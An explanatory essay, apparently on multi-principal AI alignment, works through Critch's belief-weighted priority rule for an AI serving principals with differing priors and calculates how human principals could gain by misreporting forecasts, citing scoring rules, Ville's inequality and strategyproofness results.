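# Gaming Priority Weights That Depend on Forecasts: Misreported Beliefs and Steered Outcomes

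## How an AI's priorities can come to follow its principals' forecasts

An AI system that acts for several people or organizations needs a way to trade their interests off against one another. A couple might share a household robot, for example, or several companies might share a security system. Researchers call each person, company or state that the AI acts for a principal. The usual way to balance principals' interests is to give each principal a priority weight. For each possible action, the AI calculates each principal's expected utility (how good the outcomes would be for that principal, averaged according to how probable they are), multiplies it by that principal's weight and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

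Designers normally fix the weights in advance. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on serving several users at once. They write the AI's task as such a weighted sum, with weights that come from outside the model. In their test with conflicting instructions, the weights follow rank, so a chief executive's order takes priority over an engineer's. In their meeting-scheduling test, every user counts equally. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which deals with principals who discount the future at different rates, uses a plain sum of everyone's payoffs.

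The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard justification for fixed weights. In his theorem, a policy is a complete plan for what the AI will do after each thing it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. Harsanyi showed that when all the principals hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

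People who share an AI will often disagree about the world as well as about what they want from it. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and at Berkeley, asked what happens to the theorem when the principals have different priors, meaning the probabilities they assign to events before the AI starts observing. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) found that the weights then have to shift over time toward whichever principal better predicted what the AI observes. He wanted to make sharing a better deal for two nations deciding whether to share one very powerful AI or race each other to build their own.

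### A bet on the colour of a cake

The argument rests on a small example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

The obvious plan, cutting the cake in half, gives Alice and Bob a guaranteed 20 each. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare this with a bet in which the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each values the bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both would therefore choose the bet over the even split before the box is opened.

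No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. Suppose the robot puts weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's. Once it can see the cake, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20 whatever r is. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so the colour can affect the robot's choice only when two actions tie.

| Fixed weight on Alice | What the robot does | Worth to Alice, by her beliefs | Worth to Bob, by his beliefs |
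|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob everything or splits (a tie) | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice everything or splits (a tie) | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |
| None (the bet) | Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 |

The only possible exception is a robot that uses the colour to break ties, and it still can't give both Alice and Bob 27. With a weight of exactly 1/3 on Alice, the robot could split a red cake and give Bob a green one, which is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob by their own beliefs. Alice never gets more than half a cake under that weight, so she can't reach 27. Likewise, Bob can't reach 27 when Alice's weight is 2/3.

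The two 27s rest on incompatible beliefs. The bet beats a sure half only for someone who thinks their own colour has a better than two-thirds chance, and red and green can't both have that. So anyone with consistent beliefs about the cake will think at least one of the two is making a mistake. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* uses this point to criticise the whole criterion. It contrasts bets with ordinary trade. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, a swap leaves both better off and nobody's forecast has to be wrong. The paper argues that when people's beliefs differ, the fact that everyone expects to gain is a weaker reason to go ahead. The objection concerns whether principals should want the result, not whether the mathematics is correct. Critch would presumably answer that two parties who each prefer the bet are more likely to share the machine at all.

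### The belief-weighted rule

A robot can carry out the bet if its weights change when it sees the cake. Critch's result is a formula for how they must change. At each step the AI considers every action a open to it and picks the one with the highest value of

Σⱼ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far | do(actions so far)) × Eⱼ(Uⱼ | history, a)

where the sum runs over the principals j. The starting weight wⱼ is whatever the principals agreed on when they set up the machine. Pⱼ(…) is the probability that principal j's prior gave to what the AI has in fact observed. Eⱼ(Uⱼ | history, a) is how well principal j would expect to do, by j's own beliefs, if the AI now took action a and then kept to its policy. The product of the starting weight and the probability is the principal's current priority weight, and the name used here for the whole formula is the belief-weighted rule. A principal's weight share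 is their weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of one half each, and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so her weight becomes 0.45 and his becomes 0.05. Her share of the total weight is now 0.9. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so she gets all of it. If the cake is green, the numbers swap and Bob gets all of it, so the robot carries out the bet even though nobody programmed a bet into it.

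The robot follows the same policy for any starting weight on Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82. At 0.9, it gives Alice all of a red cake and splits a green one, a policy worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob by their own beliefs.

Because the probabilities multiply, the weights can change quickly. If Alice and Bob had also disagreed by the same margin about the plate, independently of the cake, and Alice had been right both times, her weight would be 81 times Bob's. A principal who gave probability zero to something that then happens drops to a weight of zero and stays there, however accurate their later forecasts are.

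The word "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that the calculation takes the AI's actions as given, so a principal's ability to predict them doesn't matter. If the AI turns on the oven and the kitchen warms up, a principal who had expected the AI to leave the oven off loses no priority for that mistake. Their priority depends on the probability they gave to a warm kitchen if the oven went on. Critch explains that the notation gives the probability the observations would have had under a policy certain to take exactly those actions.

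The rule responds only to what the AI observes. In Critch's first version of the example, Alice and Bob agree that there is a cake and disagree only about the tint that the robot's sensors will show. A faulty camera that made the cake look red would therefore move the weights as much as a red cake would.

### Why Pareto-optimality leads there

In the cake example, the robot chooses a whole policy before it sees the cake's colour. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁ times Alice's expected utility by her beliefs plus w₂ times Bob's by his, where w₁ and w₂ are constants. With equal weights, the part of this sum that concerns a red cake is 0.5 × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (Bob's utility). The part that concerns a green cake swaps the 0.9 and the 0.1. The robot can choose its action for each colour separately, so on a red cake it acts as if Alice's weight were nine times Bob's. This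 shift comes from the differing beliefs already included in the expected utilities before the robot looks.

The general proof needs the claim that Pareto-optimal policies maximise such a sum. Critch assumes that the AI can choose between policies at random at the start. The AI can then reach every pair of expected utilities on the line between any two pairs it can reach, so the set of reachable pairs is convex, meaning it has no dents. Each point on the outer edge of a convex set is the furthest point in some direction, and that direction gives the weights.

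Critch then combines the two principals' problems into one. Each principal's view of the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision-maker who acts step by step and sees only part of the situation. In the combined problem, a hidden coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's with probability w₂. The side it lands on determines whose beliefs describe the world and whose utility is the AI's goal. The expected payoff of any policy in this problem is exactly the weighted sum from the previous step, so a policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is optimal for the combined problem.

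A single optimal decision-maker handles a hidden coin by Bayes' rule. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the cleanest statement of this step: after any history, the probability that the coin landed on principal j's side is proportional to wⱼ times the probability that j gave to the observations. Put that into the expected payoff and the belief-weighted rule comes out. (They also built a small simulated agent that changes its goal as the evidence comes in.)

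Critch calls the coin a fiction that nobody needs to believe in. He remarks that it links how the world is to what one ought to want, which philosophers like to keep separate. An AI that follows the rule acts as though each fact that supports Alice's forecasts were also evidence that her goals are the right ones. Critch prefers to interpret the rule as settling bets between the principals. If both principals would still welcome, in advance, another bet that the AI could settle, then its policy is not yet Pareto-optimal. The rule describes the state in which no such bets are left.

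Economists had studied related problems earlier. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) recounts that Robert Wilson in 1968 analysed Pareto-optimal sharing in a syndicate whose members hold different probabilities, and asked when one utility function and one set of probabilities could represent the whole group. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied how discount factors and beliefs determine which consumers survive in the long run in markets with Pareto-optimal allocations. Critch worked out the idea for a machine that acts on behalf of others as it receives observations.

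When the principals share the same beliefs, the AI can use Harsanyi's fixed weights. Both principals give the same probability to whatever the AI observes, so each weight is multiplied by the same factor, which doesn't affect any decision. If Alice and Bob are both 90% sure the cake is red and it turns out to be red, each still has half the total weight and the robot splits the cake between them.

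### What the rule takes as already known

All of this assumes that the principals' priors are common knowledge when they set up the AI, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. Each principal knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Each has also finished learning from the other's opinion, so more discussion will not remove their remaining disagreement.

Two things go wrong without it. The first is that one person may know something the other doesn't. Suppose that Bob has peeked into the box. Alice should then treat his confidence in green as evidence and change her mind instead of betting against him. Critch suggested that she might get the information from Bob in exchange for some of her starting weight, but he had no procedure for such a trade.

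The theorem also assumes that the formula uses each principal's true prior, Pⱼ. In practice the AI, or whoever builds it, would have to ask for the priors, and a principal can answer with a misreport, a stated belief that differs from the one they hold. The theorem then guarantees a policy that is Pareto-optimal for the stated beliefs, which may not be anybody's real beliefs.

Critch knew this. He ended his paper with six gaps, in order of how hard he thought they were to fill:

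- The rule takes no account of what each party could get by walking away. "Serve player 1 and ignore player 2" is Pareto-optimal too.
- Where several policies tie, the rule can't pick out one particular division of the gains.
- It has no way to trade information for influence.
- A real AI would have to learn people's utilities and priors, because nobody can write them down exactly.
- Whatever method it uses to learn them should give people a reason to be honest.
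- The model draws a clean line between the machine and the world around it, which is wrong for a machine that others may copy or simulate.

He ranked honest reporting fifth, harder than everything except the last item. His examples are a party who overstates how well it would do without a deal to win a larger starting weight, and a party who distorts its stated beliefs to make the AI's decisions seem to matter more to it than they do. He didn't discuss a party who distorts a forecast because of how it will change the weights later. MIRI wrote in *New paper*, its announcement of the result, that the methods must either encourage honesty or withstand attempts to game them.

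The NIPS (2018) referees of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* disagreed about whether this was a problem. One called it impractical to assume that the AI knows the principals' beliefs, since they might be unwilling to state them or unable to state them precisely enough. The same referee doubted that human principals would accept a Pareto-optimal outcome that struck them as unfair. Another thought that the rule itself removes the problem of cheating, because each party gains by supplying a model that explains the observations well. This is not true in general, because a principal can sometimes do better with a false report.

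Critch and Russell left a further difficulty to future work. In their model, the principals agree on a policy and then play no further part, but real principals can still act in the same world as their AI. Alice, for example, could buy some red food dye to change the outcome. Steering means acting to make a forecast come true or fail, and it can benefit a principal even when every stated belief is sincere.

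The best-known tool against misreports is the proper scoring rule, a formula that scores a probability forecast after the event so that the honest forecast has the highest expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a way to score forecasts that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. His quadratic rule, in the form that *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses, gives a score of 1 − (y − q)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone whose real belief is p, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. Alice, who believes the event is 90% likely, expects a score of 0.91 if she reports 90% and 0.90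 if she claims to be certain.

The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. It too is proper. (Waghmare and Ziegel write both rules as penalties, with the sign reversed, so that lower is better; the literature contains both conventions.)

The belief-weighted rule already contains the logarithmic scoring rule. After each observation, it multiplies a principal's weight by the probability they gave to what was observed. This adds the logarithm of that probability, which is their logarithmic score, to the logarithm of their weight. A principal who cared only about the expected logarithm of their own weight would therefore do best to report honestly. But Alice wants cake, and when the cake is red, the robot gives her all of it once her share of the weight passes two-thirds. Any weight beyond that is worth nothing to her.

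## When a false report pays: calculations on the rule itself

Principals value priority weight for what it gets them, so a false report that lowers Alice's expected weight may still get her more cake. Calculations with the formula show when this happens and whether she should overstate or understate her belief. Neither Critch nor Critch and Russell did this. The calculations are simplest if Alice lies, Bob is honest and Alice knows what Bob will report. The theorem already requires the priors to be common knowledge, so Bob would know Alice was lying, but the robot uses the belief she states.

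### Lying about the cake

Alice and Bob again start with equal weights, and the payoffs are unchanged. To pass the two-thirds threshold, a principal must have given the colour the robot sees more than twice the probability that the other gave it. If neither did, the robot splits the cake.

Suppose their beliefs are less extreme than before. Alice really thinks red is 75% likely, and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. If both report honestly and the cake is red, the robot splits it, because Alice's 75% is 1.875 times Bob's 40%, slightly less than double. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it, because his 60% is 2.4 times Alice's 25%. By her own beliefs, Alice expects 0.75 × 20 = 15.

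| Alice's stated chance of red | Red cake | Green cake | Worth to Alice, by her real beliefs | Worth to Bob, by his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Bob gets all | Split | 5 | 24 |
| Between 20% and 70% | Split | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Between 70% and 80% | Split | Bob gets all | 15 | 26 |
| Above 80% | Alice gets all | Bob gets all | 22.5 | 18 |

Alice can gain by lying in either direction. If she reports 69%, Bob's 60% on green is no longer double her 31%, so the robot splits a green cake as well and she gets 20 for certain. If she reports 85%, she gets the whole of a red cake, which is worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 to her. She loses nothing on green, because an honest report would also have got her nothing there. This second lie lowers Bob's expected utility, by his own beliefs, from 26 to 18.

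After the 85% report, the robot gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob, which is still Pareto-optimal by their real beliefs. With honest reports, it would have done the same if Alice's starting share had been about 53% instead of 50%, so the lie gets her a slightly larger share than the one she negotiated. The outcome of the 69% report is not Pareto-optimal. A robot that drew lots, following the honest policy a third of the time and the red-to-Alice, green-to-Bob policy the rest of the time, would also give Alice 20, but would give Bob 20.67 instead of 20.

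In the original example, with beliefs in red of 90% and 10%, Alice's best lie is to understate her belief. An honest report is worth 27 to her. If she reports 50%, she still gets the whole of a red cake, because 50% is five times Bob's 10%. If the cake is green, the robot splits it, because Bob's 90% is only 1.8 times her 50%. The lie is therefore worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 to her, and it leaves Bob with 18. Any report between 20% and 55% has the same effect. Her honest report is much higher than she needs to win the red cake, and it loses her half of the green one.

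Bob can lie too. In the 75% and 40% case, if he expects Alice to report 85%, he can report 50% instead of 40%. Her figure for red is then only 1.7 times his, so the robot splits a red cake, and he still gets all of a green one. This puts him back at 26 and her back at 15, and Alice would then want to change her report again. One stable pair of reports is 60% from Alice and 55% from Bob, where neither can gain by changing their own report. The robot then splits every cake and each of them gets 20. Their false reports hide most of their disagreement, so the robot no longer makes the bet that was meant to leave them both better off.

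### Dividing something by weight share

The cake example has only three possible divisions, so a small lie can change a lot. Computing time or money can be divided more finely. Suppose the AI gives each principal a fraction of the resource equal to their weight share. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, study a ranking of two forecasters that equals the weight share when the starting weights are equal. They suggest reading the ranking as the recommended probabilities for a coin flip that decides whose advice to take. If an AI chose whose instructions to follow this way, each principal would want the highest expected share. The same is true when the AI divides a resource between principals who value every extra unit equally.

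Between such people, the belief-weighted rule itself would give everything to whoever had the larger weight. A designer might add proportional division because it seems gentler.

Let w be Alice's current weight share, q her real probability for some event, p the probability that Bob reports and r the one that she reports. The average of the two reports, weighted by share, is m = wr + (1 − w)p. If the event happens, Alice's new share is wr/m. If it doesn't, her new share is w(1 − r)/(1 − m). Her expected share is therefore

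q × wr/m + (1 − q) × w(1 − r)/(1 − m)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

m/(1 − m) = √( qp / ((1 − q)(1 − p)) )

Alice should report whatever makes the odds of the average forecast equal to the geometric mean of her odds and Bob's. This target does not depend on her share, but a principal with a small share hardly moves the average, so she has to report something extreme to reach it.

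Suppose Alice believes the event is 60% likely and Bob reports 50%. The target for m is about 0.55. If her share is 20%, Alice should report about 75%. If it is 10%, she would need to report slightly more than 100% to reach the target, so her best report is 100%. If it is 80%, she should report about 56%, which is less than she believes.

The other case to check is logarithmic utility, where doubling Alice's portion is worth the same to her however much she already has. Here proportional division is exactly what the belief-weighted rule does. An extra unit is worth 1/x to someone who already has x, so the AI maximises its weighted sum by making weight divided by portion equal for both principals. The best report now satisfies

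rm / ((1 − r)(1 − m)) = qp / ((1 − q)(1 − p))

With equal shares and the same beliefs as before, this reduces to r² − 8.5r + 4.5 = 0, and the solution is about 0.57. Alice believes 60% but does best to report 57%, which is closer to Bob's view.

| Alice's starting share | Best report if she values every unit equally | Best report with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 59% |
| 20% | 75% | 58% |
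| 50% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 56% | 56% |

As noted earlier, someone who cares about the expected logarithm of their own weight does best to be honest. But Alice's portion depends on her share of the total weight. The logarithm of her share is the logarithm of her weight minus the logarithm of the total, and the total is proportional to the probability that the average forecast gave to what happened. So Alice gains when her own forecast is accurate, and also when the average forecast is inaccurate. She believes an honest report would make the average more accurate, so she moves her report a little toward Bob's number to keep the average closer to what she thinks is his mistake.

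These gains are small. With a 20% share and linear value, Alice's expected share is 20.5% if she is honest and 20.8% if she tells the best lie. With a 10% share, it is 10.3% if she is honest and 10.9% if she lies. With logarithmic utility and equal shares, lying benefits her about as much as a 0.16% larger portion would. By contrast, the best lie in the cake example raised her expected utility by half, from 15 to 22.5. The incentive to lie is much greater when the AI makes all-or-nothing decisions and the weights are close to a threshold.

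### Which way the lie goes

To find which direction of misreporting benefits Alice, let s be her share of the total weight after the observation and v(s) the value she places on it. Starting from an honest report, she gains by slightly exaggerating her difference from Bob if v′(s) × s(1 − s) is larger at the share she will have if events support her forecast over Bob's than at the share she will have if they support his. Here v′(s) is the rate at which v(s) rises with her share. The factor s(1 − s) appears because a given change in a report moves her share most when it is about half.

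If Alice values every unit equally, v′(s) is constant and the expression is largest at a share of one half. A principal with a small share should therefore exaggerate, and one with a large share should move toward the other's view. At exactly one half, the best report also depends on the size of the disagreement. If Bob reports 50%, Alice's best report is 60.1% when she believes 60%, but 100% when she believes 90%. With logarithmic utility the expression is 1 − s, which falls as her share rises, so she should always move her report toward Bob's.

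In the cake example, Alice's value changes only when her share crosses one-third or two-thirds, so she should find out which thresholds she can cross without losing much. When she believed red was 75% likely, she was just short of the upper threshold on red and could reach it by overstating that probability. When she believed red was 90% likely, she was far enough past the upper threshold on red that she could understate the probability and reach the lower threshold on green while staying above the upper one on red.

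A principal may gain by overstating or understating their belief, depending on how large their share already is, how much they value having more, and what the other principal reports.

Honesty is always best for Alice in this two-person setting only if she values a share s at log(s/(1 − s)), up to a constant and a scale factor. This is the logarithm of the ratio of her weight to Bob's. Her report doesn't affect Bob's weight, so the term that gave her a reason to lie disappears. But this value goes to infinity as her share approaches 100%, and nobody values the last part of a finite cake that highly. Economists have proved much more general results about when some lie must benefit the person who tells it.

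### What a lie costs over time

All the calculations so far involve one observation and one decision. An AI that serves its principals for years will make many observations.

Suppose Alice believes that each of a series of independent events is 60% likely but reports 80%. Compared with honest reporting, each event that happens multiplies her weight by 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, and each event that doesn't multiplies it by 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. By her own beliefs, the average of these factors is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1.

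This holds for any lie. The factor for each outcome is the stated probability divided by the real one. Averaging these factors using the real probabilities cancels the real probabilities and leaves the sum of the stated ones, which is 1. So Alice expects the ratio of her lying weight to her honest weight to average 1, however long she lies and however she varies her reports.

So by Alice's own beliefs, the chance of the ratio ever reaching K is at most 1/K. This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's work of 1939. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) explains that the ratio of two probabilities for what happened is the final capital of someone who started with 1 and bet against one forecast at the odds it implied. By lying, Alice bets against her own beliefs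 at odds she thinks are fair, so she can't expect to come out ahead, and her chance of multiplying her stake by 20 is at most 5%.

Her typical result is worse than her average one. The logarithm of the ratio changes by 0.6 × ln(4/3) + 0.4 × ln(1/2) = −0.105 per observation on average. This average loss of 0.105 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her real belief and her stated one. A loss of one nat divides the ratio by about 2.72. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), which uses the same idea to compare models of brain activity, credits the betting interpretation to a 1956 report by J. L. Kelly Jr.

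If six of the first ten events happen, as Alice expects, the lie cuts her weight to 35% of what it would have been. After fifty events, thirty of which happened, her weight is about 0.5% of what it would have been. By her own beliefs, the chance that the lie has left her with more weight than an honest report would have is 17% after ten events and about 5% after fifty.

This is a real deterrent against someone who wants to take over the AI by lying, but it has several gaps.

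The inequality limits large gains but has little effect on small ones. For K = 2, it only caps the chance at half. In the cake example with 75% and 40%, Alice needed to raise her weight by just 7% to get all of a red cake. Her chance of succeeding was 75%, and the limit for a gain of that size is about 94%.

The loss from a false report can also come too late to deter it. Suppose there is a cake every day, with the same beliefs each time, independent colours and weights that carry over, and Bob is always honest. If Alice reports 85% every day instead of her real 75%, she expects to gain 7.5 on the first day and nothing on the second and third. She expects to lose about 4.2 on the fourth day, nothing on the fifth, 3.0 on the sixth and 3.5 on the seventh. The lie therefore leaves her ahead over any run of up to six cakes and behind after seven. Even then her loss is limited, because she thinks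 Bob's forecasts are so bad that her weight will grow relative to his whether she lies or not, by an average of 0.25 nats a day if she is honest and 0.22 if she lies. She expects to end up with nearly every cake in both cases.

A principal who wants one big win rather than a steady advantage can reach the limit exactly. If Alice claims to be certain of five events in a row, each of which she thinks is 60% likely, she has a 7.8% chance of ending up with almost 13 times the weight that honest reports would have given her. Otherwise she loses all her weight. This would be a foolish gamble for most people, but it might appeal to someone whose starting weight is so small that the AI ignores them anyway.

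Finally, the argument uses Alice's own beliefs. This is the right way to judge whether she is tempted to lie, but it doesn't predict what will happen to her. If the events really happen 80% of the time, her false report is more accurate than her sincere one, and she will gain from it.

### Comparing one forecaster with another

The AI never sees Alice's real beliefs, so it can only compare her reports with Bob's. The theory of how well such comparisons work began with a discouraging result about testing forecasters one at a time.

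A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. According to Kavaler and Smorodinsky, Foster and Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. Sandroni later proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that a real expert is sure to pass.

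Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that when there are two forecasters, a test based on reputation can identify which one knows the true probabilities. The test reaches any desired precision within a fixed time, and the tester needs no prior knowledge of those probabilities. They explain that the trick that lets an ignorant forecaster pass alone no longer works when the other forecaster knows the truth. Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe the test as a comparison of likelihoods, meaning the probabilities that each expert gave to everything that happened. They add that the test picks the informed expert unless the uninformed one made forecasts close to the informed one's.

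The belief-weighted rule makes the same comparison, so this counts in its favor. If Bob knows the true probabilities and Alice keeps reporting ones far from them, her share will shrink toward zero.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky found a flaw in that test, however. It fully favors whoever is ahead, no matter how small the lead. Suppose one forecaster claims to be certain of what then happens on the first day, another gives it 40%, and the two agree about everything afterward. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test ranks the first forecaster as better forever, while the forecasters' weight shares, starting from equal weights, would stay at about 71% and 29%. An AI that always sided with whoever was ahead would therefore let a forecaster gain a permanent advantage from a single bold claim.

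Their own ranking divides each forecaster's likelihood by the sum of the two, just as the weight share does. They prove that it satisfies three conditions. First, it does not depend on who the forecasters are. Second, neither forecaster can think it likely that the ranking will strongly favour the other. Third, a forecaster who gives some set of outcomes a much higher probability than the other does has a real chance of the higher ranking if one of those outcomes occurs. Any ranking that satisfies all three is essentially the same as this one. A designer who chose a different formula to remove the incentive to lie would have to give up one of these conditions, all of which seem reasonable. But the conditions concern only how well the forecasters did, and neither forecaster in the model has a stake in the ranking.

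They also prove that the comparison is quick. For any level of precision, there is a fixed number of periods, the same for all pairs of forecasters, after which, with high probability, either the ranking has settled firmly on the informed forecaster or the two forecasts have differed noticeably in no more than that number of periods. The second case covers a principal who lies rarely or only slightly. If Alice lies about one event and is honest about everything else, the lie raises or lowers her weight by a single factor, and no later evidence will correct it. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that no test can always pick out the correct forecaster in such cases.

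Bob usually isn't an expert who knows the truth, either. Suppose the events happen 60% of the time, as Alice believes, and Bob reports 50%. If Alice is honest, her weight grows relative to Bob's by an average of 0.02 nats per event. If she reports 80%, it shrinks by an average of 0.085 nats per event, and Bob eventually gets nearly all the weight. But she can exaggerate up to about 69% and still gain weight relative to him in the long run. The AI shifts weight toward whoever's reports are more accurate, so how far she can exaggerate depends on how inaccurate Bob is.

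### Exaggerating how much the AI's choice matters

So far, lies have only changed the weights. Beliefs also affect the other term in the belief-weighted rule, the expected utilities. This made no difference in the cake example because everyone agreed on what each division was worth. When principals disagree about what the options are worth, one of them can exaggerate their stake in the AI's decision, as Critch warned.

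Suppose Alice and Bob share a security robot that can guard only one of their shops tonight. They have equal weights, a burglary would cost either of them 100, and a guarded shop is safe. Alice thinks her shop has a 10% chance of being burgled if unguarded, and Bob thinks his has a 15% chance. Guarding is therefore worth 10 to Alice and 15 to Bob, so the robot guards Bob's shop if both report honestly. If Alice claims that her risk is 20%, the robot guards hers instead. By their real beliefs, the expected loss rises from 10 to 15, and Bob bears all of it.

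Alice loses no weight for this lie. The robot guarded her shop and saw no burglary there, as she had said it would. Her false 20% was about what would have happened if the robot had stayed away, which nobody will observe. That forecast counts against her only if the lie fails and the robot leaves her shop unguarded. This would have happened if Bob had reported a 25% risk, and she would then have lost about 0.04 nats on average.

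Ville's inequality can't help here, because there is nothing to compare. The theory of testing experts can't help either. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it an advantage that their test doesn't use "counterfactual" predictions. That is an advantage when judging weather forecasters, because their forecasts don't affect the weather, but the robot's actions determine which of Alice's predictions anyone can check. The robot could test her claim only by leaving her shop unguarded on some nights.

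This lie is also hard to distinguish from a lie about values. Alice could have told the truth about the 10% risk and claimed that a burglary would cost her 200. The robot would have calculated the same 20 and acted the same way, so checking beliefs alone isn't enough. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies a related problem, in which someone has a private belief that matters for a decision and a second private characteristic. Its contracts must make telling the truth at least as good for that person as any combination of false reports about the two, which is stricter than requiring honesty about the belief alone. The model assumes that the contract's designer knows how beliefs and the other characteristic are distributed among the people they might face. The builder of Alice and Bob's robot would need to know something similar about shopkeepers.

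## Which rules leave no one a reason to lie

The lies in the last section worked for particular beliefs and starting weights, which leaves open whether a better formula could prevent them. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, found every rule that meets one mild condition and gives nobody a reason to lie. There are few such rules, and the belief-weighted rule is not one of them.

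### States, outcomes and plans

Their model has a list of states, which are the ways the world might turn out, and a list of at least three outcomes. A plan assigns an outcome to each state. In the cake example, the states are "red" and "green", and the outcomes are that Alice gets the whole cake, that she and Bob split it, and that Bob gets the whole cake. This makes nine possible plans. The bet is the plan that gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob.

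Each principal has a probability for every state and a value for every outcome, and the values are the same in every state. They report both, and a rule turns the reports into a plan. A rule is strategyproof if, whatever the others report, no principal can do better by their own beliefs and values than by reporting both truthfully.

The mild condition is unanimity, which requires the rule to choose a plan if it is every principal's favourite. A principal's favourite plan gives their favourite outcome in every state, so unanimity applies only when all the principals want the same outcome. If Alice is on a diet and both she and Bob want him to eat the cake, the rule must give it to him whatever its colour.

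Bahel and Sprumont proved that a rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it picks some principal's favourite outcome in every state and settles whose favourite by one of these methods, or by a combination of them:

- A constant rule fixes in advance who controls each state. For example, Alice decides what happens to a red cake and Bob decides what happens to a green one, whatever they believe about the colour.
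- A bilaterally dictatorial rule offers one principal a fixed menu of sets of states. That principal controls the set they think most likely, and another principal controls the rest. Alice might name the colour she thinks likelier and leave the other to Bob. If the cake could also be blue, the menu might contain every pair of colours, so that Alice picks two and Bob gets the third.
- A bilaterally consensual rule starts by giving two principals a set of states each. It swaps the sets only if each principal thinks the other's set is likelier than their own.

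With more states, a designer can sort them into groups and use a different method and pair of principals for each. Expected values add up across states, so a lie about one group can't help with another. But no single state can depend on more than two principals' reports.

Bahel and Sprumont illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with a council that uses a horse race to decide where to build an airport. Ann, Bob and Chuck each have a horse, and whoever's horse wins chooses the site. Ann gets the horse she says is most likely to win, and her answer determines which horses Bob and Chuck get. She believes horses 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 52%, 12% and 36%. She likes Bob's favourite site as much as her own and sees no value in Chuck's. If she honestly names horse 1, Bob gets horse 2, and she has a 64% chance of a site she likes. If she names horse 3, Bob gets horse 1, and her chance rises to 88%.

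### Why there is no room for compromise

None of these methods picks an outcome that is nobody's favourite. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing among three airport sites, and each one's favourite is the other's least favourite. Both rate the third site 0.99, on a scale where their favourite scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. A strategyproof and unanimous rule still can't choose the third site.

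The proof uses the lemma that, under a strategyproof rule, swapping two neighbouring outcomes in a principal's reported ranking, such as the second and the third, can't change the states in which any other outcome occurs. For given beliefs, such a rule can respond only to the order of the outcomes, not to how much the principal prefers one to another, so the two outcomes might be worth almost the same to the principal. If swapping them then changed when some other outcome occurred, one of the two reports would be better for the principal whichever order was true.

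For two principals and a cake, the result follows quickly from the lemma. Suppose Alice ranks the split last, behind Bob getting everything. If she swapped her top two outcomes, she and Bob would both most want Bob to get everything, and unanimity would give Bob every cake. The swap can't have changed when the robot splits, so the robot wasn't splitting before it either. The same argument works for Bob, so the robot never splits if either of them ranks the split last.

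Now suppose both rank the split second, and the robot gives a red cake to Alice and splits a green one. If Alice moves the split to the bottom of her ranking, she still gets the red cakes, but the green ones go to Bob because the robot no longer splits them. If Bob then moves the split to the bottom of his ranking too, the allocation stays the same.

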